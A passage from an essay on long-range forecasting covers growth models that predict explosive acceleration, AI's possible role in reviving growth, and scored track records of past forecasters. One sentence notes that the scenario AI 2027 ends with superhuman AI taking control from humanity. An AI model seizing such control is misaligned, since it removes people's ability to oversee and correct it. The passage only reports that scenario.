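Estimates of the next mode's speed also depend heavily on the details of the model. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put its doubling time at between one month and four years. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson's paper described the evidence as only "weakly" suggestive of a doubling time measured in days. In the May 2000 version, he also used only data up to 1900 to forecast twentieth-century growth. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase, and a simpler one that adds four exponential curves predicted a 35-fold increase. The actual increase was 37-fold.

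His preferred version has not predicted growth well since then either. In the model, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate that year is the average of their separate rates, about 5.5%. The model's rate for 2000 is about 5%. According to Roodman, actual world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year.

Hanson's curves fit the past with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so we would expect his to fit better.

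The two theories also differ on the years before an acceleration. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up, so decades of slower growth count against that theory. In Hanson's model, growth can stay steady until a new mode arrives and then change within a few years. Slow growth today is therefore only weak evidence against a fourth mode, just as good results from AI so far are only weak evidence against Shapira's Icarus graph. This makes Hanson's theory hard to refute in the near term, though his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* says the future will test it within a century or so.

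### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to allow for luck. He released a draft of his technical paper in June 2020. The version posted in May 2026 still carries the 2020 date, and its data end in 2019. It models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If Y is gross world product, its change over a very short time dt is:

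dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

The first term is output that people reinvest in the sources of growth, such as tools, skills and ideas. If B is above zero, this term rises faster than the economy. The second term is usually negative and covers what wears out or is lost. The last term covers shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, and dW is its random part. Shocks get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose their exact form because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that this may misrepresent how random history has been.

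Using data going back to 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. In some, the economy took off thousands of years earlier than it really did, and in others it still hadn't by the year 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

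When the simulations start from 2019 instead, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of about 2031 to 2063. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure depends on the equation being correct, and Roodman notes that his ranges don't account for uncertainty about the model's structure.

Roodman fitted the model to the same history it matches, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. He also ran a harder test, predicting each observation using only earlier data. Output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles. So the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades.

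The predicted date has also moved later as more data were added. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. With a different set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, the date was 2022, which has already passed.

His simpler curve, without random shocks, also reaches infinity in 2047. It puts output in 2026 at about $133 trillion, in 1990 dollars, with growth of more than 8% a year. Actual output was $73.6 trillion in 2019. Even if it had kept growing as fast as it did between 2000 and 2019, it would be only about $95 trillion in 2026. At that growth rate, and with the same B, the formula for the time left puts infinity about fifty years after 2019, instead of the curve's twenty-eight.

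### Why economists can't simply dismiss the infinity

Ordinary economic theory leads to the same result as Roodman's curve, and this is a better argument for his result than the curve's fit. In Roodman's illustration, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so they add four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output is multiplied by nine, to 36. The growth rate keeps rising because everyone can use a new idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a drill.

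The standard growth model, developed by Robert Solow and others in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Its steady growth comes from that assumption. Yet American income per person has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman thinks economists have no equally simple explanation for this. The steadiness may therefore be temporary, but two centuries of reliable data are also evidence that something in modern economies holds growth back.

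Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and production needs energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed almost to nothing. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that civilisation is unstable and could grow explosively, collapse or do both.

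This is a reasonable warning, but the historical data support only half of it. The model he fitted to the data gives almost no chance of anything but explosive growth. The collapse comes from a separate simulation whose numbers he chose for illustration, and he hopes it is unrealistic. Estimating the risk of collapse requires evidence about particular dangers, such as climate change or engineered diseases.

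### Four million people at $400 each

The early figures behind all these curves are partly guesswork. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE because he multiplied an estimated four million people by $400, a standard figure for subsistence income. For many later dates before 1500, he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he assumed that income rose and fell with population. European incomes probably rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the land, but his assumption makes average world income fall between 1300 and 1400.

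A worse problem is that Hanson's earliest figures probably rest on a mistaken estimate. He used a published figure of about half a million humans alive some 750,000 years ago. Roodman found that the area and population density behind that figure multiply to 9.65 million, more than twice the number Roodman assumes for 10,000 BCE. He contacted its author, who readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

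Roodman tested how much such errors matter by making the ancient figures much lower or higher. The median date moved only between 2043 and 2050, because modern data largely determine it. But the claim that growth has been accelerating smoothly all along depends heavily on the ancient data. In the model, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off if the data started a million years ago, but take-off was almost certain if they started in 10,000 BCE.

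His main series also has very few independent observations, because each of its 36 data points depends heavily on the one before, and the record contains only two large accelerations. Two jumps in growth can look much like a smooth curve when the points between them are sparse and uncertain. Yakovenko found that population growth sped up roughly fourfold around 1700, which looks more like a shift to a different pattern of growth than a steady trend.

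The date when the curve reaches infinity also depends on which centuries a researcher extrapolates from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts it between 1700 and 2000 using growth from about 0 to 500 CE, around 2100 using growth from 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century using growth from 1300 to 1950. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits von Foerster's own data reasonably well.

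In an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter who had written a mathematical paper on the subject conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. That seems right for choosing between a smooth curve and a series of steps, but we don't need good ancient data to know that growth is much faster now than it was in the Middle Ages.

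### Could AI replace the missing people?

The fall in births is a more serious objection than the poor data, because it affects what caused the acceleration. For most of history, higher output supported more people, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. Once richer societies began having fewer children, higher output no longer led to more people. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median date at which population became infinite was 2175, more than a century later than the date for output, and even that is hard to take seriously while birth rates are falling.

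Spending on research has partly replaced the link, since a richer world can afford to employ more of its people as scientists, but that can't go on indefinitely if the population stops growing. Ideas may also be getting harder to find. In Roodman's model, this alone would not prevent an explosion unless each discovery made the next one much harder than recent American data suggest. But the model assumes that people can keep turning extra output into workers, skills and technology.

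Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slowing population growth ended the trend von Foerster had extrapolated to infinity, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. A company that doubled its income could then double its research staff within months by buying more computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Better research would produce better AI and more income, which could buy more computers. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

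The argument explains why growth slowed and how it might speed up again, which a fitted curve cannot do. But it works only if AI can do nearly all of the research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a new product instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be at most ten times as fast, however much computing power the AI had. Growth could jump, as in Hanson's model, without accelerating towards infinity. The limits that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, such as clinical trials and slow-moving institutions, would have the same effect.

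Evidence on whether AI can do that last tenth would have to come from research itself, not from figures for the output of ancient Rome. For example, laboratories that use more AI might keep making discoveries faster, or they might run into delays elsewhere. If the loop did return, it should eventually show up in world growth too. A decade of growth at 6% or 8% a year would be a clear break with the recent past, whereas another decade at about 3% would again push back the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity.

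### Faster growth and better lives

Growth rates have changed enormously before, and few people at the time foresaw how much, which is a good reason not to assume that today's rate is permanent. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that Hanson's steps and a smooth hyperbola lead to the same broad conclusion, a dramatic acceleration this century. But they aren't independent evidence, because both extrapolate from the same two revolutions. A forecaster might reasonably use them to raise the probability she gives to crossing a transformative threshold by 2100, but she shouldn't take 2047 as the expected date.

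In the earlier example that combined two futures, the curves give evidence about p, the chance of crossing the threshold by a given year, but almost none about q, the chance that life is better afterwards.

A larger economy also doesn't necessarily mean better lives. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, the world's population grew roughly a hundredfold, while average income rose only from about $400 to $566, according to the estimates in Roodman's paper. Nearly all the economic growth supported more people at close to subsistence. Most of the large gains in income per person came in the past two centuries, when population growth eventually slowed and the hyperbola stopped fitting the data.

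In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues described optimists who welcomed population growth because it meant more customers, voters or "devoted souls", and pessimists who feared that it would exhaust resources and lead to a loss of human dignity. Growth driven by AI would invite a similar dispute. Roodman suggests that accountants a century from now might include the welfare of artificial minds in world output, and that such minds might vastly outnumber people. Output could then rise a thousandfold while human incomes stayed the same or fell.

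## How old forecasts of the future turned out

Checking old forecasts is the obvious way to find out whether anyone can predict events decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for Open Philanthropy with forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and mainly found that it is difficult to learn much this way. People arguing over whether long-range forecasting works usually list a few successes or blunders that support their view. Several researchers have instead scored large collections of forecasts, but Muehlhauser thought the old forecasts had faults that careful scoring could not repair.

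### What is wrong with the record

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" was. Another from the same year was for "wide access" to a central data store, which could mean thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1980 forecast of world population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, 4% above the real figure of about 6.1 billion, and anyone counting hits and misses has to decide whether that is close enough.

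Most of the old forecasters didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if they gave each forecast a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

The record also lacks baselines, because hardly anyone collected information on how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions. Without that comparison, a researcher can't tell a skilled forecaster from a cautious one who scored well by predicting what everybody already expected.

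The forecasters also had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked may gain more from being interesting than from being accurate.

These faults make hit rates hard to interpret, and the scored collections offer mostly hit rates. But the faults don't show that long-range forecasting fails.

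### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who turned to futurism, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts judge the list in 2002, and Muehlhauser (2016) examined the results in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business computing well, and gave some of their worst ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

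The averaging rule was strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 (it had come true) and three gave it a 3 ("not yet"), the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, even though most of them thought it had come true. The 45% may therefore be a little low.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is a bigger problem. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. He supports this reading with the book's next list, of "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

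If they had given each of the 100 a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They may have meant something weaker by "great likelihood", but even 65% for each would have scored 0.29, which is still worse.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, is more generous in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He separates whether forecasters were overconfident from whether they said interesting things that were reasonably likely to be right. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but a reader who knows this can lower her confidence in their forecasts to 45% and still get some use from them. How useful they are depends on what informed people in 1967 already expected, and nobody asked such people about these 100 innovations.

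Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored a more varied set of forecasts and tested what made them accurate. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered short horizons, and no other factor made a statistically significant difference. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Forecasters placed events too early about as often as too late, which counts against the common impression, repeated in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists usually predict events too early. Muehlhauser found this study unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but he wasn't convinced by either study's model of how random guesses would have done. Karnofsky quotes overall hit rates of 76% and 37% for two of the collections Muehlhauser identified, and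 says the numbers are difficult to interpret without a feel for how hard the forecasts were.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky was responding to Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against choosing only those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky picked the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

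Arb collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, extracted the predictions related in some way to technology, and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The results below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead and exclude the ambiguous ones. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assumed they looked as far ahead as the author's average prediction.

| | What technology could do | How technology would affect the economy and culture | All |
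|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44% |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 47% |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 32% |

All three writers were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how people would use them. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on a wide reading of old predictions, also concludes that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be feasible but show little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences. Keynes fits this pattern too, as he was right about growth but wrong about working hours.

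Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, based partly on Arb's difficulty ratings. Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions, Clarke on 58% and Heinlein on 6%. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest. This may be because the raters already knew which predictions had come true and rated those as more difficult. Their top difficulty grade was "prescient", which most people would use only for a correct prediction. Heinlein's 6% suggests that hindsight didn't determine all the ratings, but the percentages for Asimov and Clarke are probably too high.

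The overall hit rates are also uncertain. Arb found 14 of Asimov's 66 predictions ambiguous, and Asimov's hit rate is 35% if those all count as wrong and 56% if they all count as right. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model re-mark a newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions they had both picked out. The model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run, so the number of predictions used to calculate a hit rate is also partly a matter of judgement.

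### Why Luu's marks are so much lower

Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy. Among those who had made enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He claims 86%, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The longer horizon may explain the lower accuracy, but Kurzweil may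 also have made bolder predictions for the later date.

A gap between 86% and 7% must come mostly from what each grader counted as correct. Luu wasn't harsh in every respect, since he gave credit for predictions that came true for reasons the futurist hadn't foreseen. But he watches for vague statements that futurists later claim as successes, and for the advantage of making many predictions. A futurist who gets 20 of 500 predictions right can point to 20 successes despite a hit rate of 4%.

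Luu and Karnofsky also chose different forecasters. Professional futurists make their living from striking visions, and Luu found that the inaccurate ones tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject, with only a "cocktail party" understanding of each. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and he assumed that this would accelerate to more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by only about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

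For contrast, Luu scored some forecasters he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, with a generally accurate picture of where his industry was going, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%. Luu credits Yegge's deep knowledge of his field, which seems plausible. But he picked these people because he already thought they had done well, so he can't show that knowledge made them accurate. He also mentions that Steve Ballmer, then running Microsoft, had excellent information and still said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Caplan makes conservative predictions and bets against people who make wild ones, so his perfect score mostly shows that a hit rate favours safe predictions.

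Luu asks whether anyone should rely on these forecasters, and the answer for most of them is no. Karnofsky asks instead whether long-range prediction is hopeless, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. He says that even if forecasts about AI are no better than Asimov's, a hit rate of about 50% is enough to take that possibility seriously.

He is right that a claim of that importance doesn't need to be probable to deserve attention. But Asimov's rate came from a particular mixture of easy and hard predictions, so it can't be transferred to another forecast. It also fell to a third for his predictions about society. The claim that a technology will transform civilisation is about society as well as machines, so the lower rate is the closer comparison, though still a loose one.

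### Old forecasts of global warming

Several of Muehlhauser's complaints do not apply to climate models, because they produce numerical projections that researchers can check against measured temperatures and compare with a simple baseline. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

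They tested each projection in two ways. One compared the projected warming with the observed warming. By that test 10 of the 17 were consistent with observations, four were too hot and three too cool. The other test allowed for the fact that climate scientists can't be expected to foresee how much fuel people will burn. It used "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The researchers divided the warming by the forcing, for both the model and the real world, and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

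3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

This gives the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide that each record implies. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. For a given amount of forcing, the model overestimated warming by only about a fifth, which is within the margin of error. The projection was therefore a poor forecast of actual temperatures but a good estimate of how much warming a given rise in forcing would cause.

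The average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. In 1970, "no change" was a reasonable benchmark, because many people thought the world had been cooling for decades. By 2001 it was a weak one, and extending the recent trend would have been a fairer test. It is also easier for a forecast to be rated "consistent" over a short and noisy period. Some of the early successes were partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their forecasts too hot, and left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made them too cool.

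According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the UN's climate panel projected in 1996 that the seas would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres in thirty years, and they rose by about 9. But the panel underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about one. The ice-sheet error made little difference to the thirty-year total, but a similar error could matter a great deal over the next hundred years because ice sheets might collapse.

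With those reservations, these forecasts have the best record in this section, over horizons of up to forty years. The models describe a few physical processes that work the same way in every decade, and they take assumptions about human behaviour as separate inputs.

### The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to include human behaviour in their forecast. They built a computer model, World3, in which population, food, industry, resources and pollution all affect one another. After running it with different assumptions, they concluded that food production, industrial output and finally population would decline within a century if the world kept pursuing economic growth.

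Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four of the scenarios with real data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops over the next decade or so. One of these ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while in the other new technology softens the decline. The most hopeful scenario, in which society deliberately stabilises itself, fitted worst, though Herrington notes that the differences were rarely big.

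A close fit between World3 and the data up to 2020 can't show which of the model's scenarios the world is following, because several variables hardly differ between the scenarios until after that date. Population and output rise over those years in both the collapse scenario and the gentle-decline scenario, as they did in reality. Newspaper readers could easily take the fit to mean that collapse is on its way. Von Foerster's formula also fitted decades of population growth, but it didn't reliably predict what came next. World3's record would be more impressive if the model had beaten a simple extension of the trends of 1972.

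*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a later version of the model to fit the data better. The model still overshot and collapsed in the coming decade, with higher and later peaks than in the original. Recalibration is a reasonable way to improve a model, but if researchers keep moving the peak as the years pass, no data will ever count against it. Their result is useful because the coming decade will test it. If industrial output and food production are still growing in the late 2030s, the recalibrated model will have failed, however well it fits past data.

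### A story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI (Kokotajlo, 2021). He made his best guess about the next year, assumed it had happened, and did the same for the year after, but he did not say that it would all come true.

Daniel Kokotajlo reviews how his predictions turned out in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw a surge of excitement about chatbots in 2023 and training runs costing over $100 million. He expected models to improve by writing "notes to self" before answering, which resembles what researchers now call chain of thought. He also expected companies to assemble models into "bureaucracies", much like today's teams of agents, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

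His errors were mostly about other things. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate worlds for different political groups, and he now says he was probably wrong. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but the true number is over a billion. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on a later scenario, adds in *Introducing AI 2027* that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as the forecast had said.

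By one reader's count, 7 of the story's 9 claims about 2022 were entirely right, as were 5 of 10 about 2023 and 7 of 16 about 2024. A decline is expected when each year's claims build on guesses about the year before. The whole story was very unlikely to come true, because even with only 35 claims, each independent and 80% likely, the chance of getting all of them right would have been about 1 in 2,500.

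This is a remarkable record, especially on the order in which the technology developed. But it is partly a result of selection, since far fewer people would still be discussing the story if most of it had turned out wrong. A proper comparison would cover all the detailed AI scenarios that people wrote around 2021, including the forgotten ones. Karnofsky avoided this problem by choosing his writers before he knew how their forecasts had turned out.

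Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that culminates in superhuman AI capable of taking control from humanity. When Collier asked how much his earlier success should make her believe it, he said it should count for something, but not without limit. The new scenario covers fewer years, he said, but more technological change. His earlier forecast described a few steps from systems that predict text to systems that act as agents, while *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, new designs and an intelligence explosion. His record is good evidence that he understands how the field develops in the near term. But it covers only the period before AI became transformative, and his weakest predictions were about how society would respond.

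### The bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The famines of the 1970s were terrible, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and the death rate fell.

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it had fallen. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper. The bundle lost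 about 58% of its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) found in *Luck or skill?* that Ehrlich would have won the bet in roughly three-fifths of the other ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices swing widely from decade to decade, and Simon happened to start when they were high. His win therefore doesn't prove that optimists understand the world better than pessimists, though people still cite it as proof.

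That doesn't make Ehrlich right, since a war or a boom can raise a price over ten years without the world running out of anything. Farmer and Lafond's evidence that mineral prices changed comparatively little over a century of rapid population growth supports Simon's broader view better than the bet does. The bet had exact terms, a date and money at stake, as Muehlhauser wanted, but it gave only one data point, and the prices it tracked were only loosely connected to whether people would be better off.

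### What failed prophecies of doom prove

Ehrlich was one of many pessimists whose predictions failed. Luu informally reviewed well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Many made predictions too vague to score, and the rest tended to predict collapses that didn't happen. Some people conclude from this record that the next warning will be wrong too.

Past failures are a fair reason to be sceptical at first of most forecasts of doom. Famines, depressions and wars leave survivors to record them, so we would know if forecasters had often been right about them. Someone who has predicted five famines that didn't happen deserves less trust about the sixth. But the list of failed utopian forecasts is at least as long, so the record supports suspicion of dramatic forecasts in general and gives no special reason for optimism.

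Extinction forecasts are different, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. Every extinction forecast that anyone has checked was wrong, but this would be true even if the risk had been high. These failures are therefore much weaker evidence that the risk is low than they seem.

The missing evidence is not a reason for alarm, though some people treat it as one. Suppose a woman thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right: a prophet who gives a 50% chance of extinction by a certain date, and a sceptic who gives 1%. If she is alive after that date, then by the ordinary rules of probability her confidence in the prophet should fall from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. If she thinks her survival can't count as evidence, because she could never have observed anything else, her confidence should stay at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which is right, but her confidence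 doesn't rise on either view. Evidence of a danger has to come from elsewhere, such as what a virus or a weapon can do.

A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, in which case it shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

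Anyone whose prophecy fails can say that people listened, so the excuse needs evidence. The forecaster should be able to show that people changed what they did, and that the change was large and early enough to prevent the harm. Chemists can do this for ozone, because they can measure the gases and calculate what would have happened without the treaty. Hausfather and colleagues did much the same when they separated a model's physics from the guesses about emissions that went into it. Ehrlich ruled out this excuse by writing that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

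When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether people prevented it or it was never going to happen. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread dates after 1999, and very little went wrong. Programmers who had found and fixed serious faults credited these repairs. But little went wrong in countries that had spent much less, either, which suggests that at least some of the money was spent on a danger smaller than the warnings claimed.

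## Studies that scored experts' probabilities

Researchers can avoid most of the faults in old forecasts by asking people for probabilities on precisely worded questions, then comparing the answers with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the mid-1980s. He and his colleagues have since scored forecasts made one to 25 years ahead, and collected others that nobody can score until 2100.

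### Twenty years of political forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. In an example Collins gives in *Expert Political judgment*, a question could offer three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert would rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The experts answered about 28,000 questions, giving 82,361 forecasts if each outcome is counted separately.

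Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical methods. One gave each outcome the same probability, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Others used base rates, or assumed that whatever had been happening in a particular country would continue. The most elaborate were statistical models fitted to past data. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports how they did on a measure where higher is better:

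| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Extending the recent trend in each case | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Equal probabilities (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Base rates from the recent past | −0.045 to −0.025 |

The experts narrowly beat random guessing but lost to simple extrapolation. The best of them predicted about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models predicted 47% on average. Base rates from the recent past did worst of all, so they are not a safe default. Their accuracy depends on how closely the future period matches the past one.

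The experts did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, estimate that more knowledge stops helping much once a forecaster knows roughly as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

Accuracy also fell as experts forecast further ahead. Tetlock and Gardner say in *Superforecasting* that the experts found it easiest to beat chance on questions about the next year, and came close to chance on questions three to five years out. The main study included hardly any forecasts beyond five years, so it can't support some readers' conclusion that nobody can forecast politics further ahead than that.

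### Experts with one big idea

Experts' education, experience, access to secret information and left-right politics made no reliable difference to their accuracy. Their style of thinking made the most difference. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe it. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many ideas and doubt all of them. On the measure in the table, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, so hedgehogs did worse than the chimp.

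Foxes were also better at changing their minds. When events surprised them, they revised their probabilities about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence should have cut a person's confidence in a forecast from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

Tetlock also measured whether experts were "boomsters", who were optimistic about human potential, or "doomsters", who were pessimistic. The distinction had a weak but statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and moderates were generally somewhat more accurate than extremists. Extreme views had little effect on foxes' accuracy but greatly reduced hedgehogs' accuracy. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that such hedgehogs were especially likely to be wrong about the longer term, and that knowing more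 made them worse because they used their knowledge selectively to justify ever more extreme forecasts.

The book's most useful result for anyone judging a columnist's outlook is that a hopeful or gloomy view of humanity did little harm to experts' accuracy unless they derived every forecast from it. But this result describes averages over forecasts of a few years, and a hedgehog may occasionally be right about something that every fox has missed.

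Well-known experts were slightly less accurate than obscure ones. Tetlock's explanation is that broadcasters choose hedgehogs, because a confident expert with a simple story makes better television than one who keeps saying "however". Fame itself probably doesn't make people worse at forecasting. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, add that hedgehogs can still be useful in combination. The average of their forecasts was close to the average of the foxes', which suggests that the errors of optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs largely cancel out. Tschoegl suggests consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one.

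### What the chimpanzee comparison leaves out

People often summarise the book by saying that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock, wrote that the experts chose the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a chimpanzee would have beaten the vast majority of them. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the British politician Michael Gove had taken the book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit, and called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

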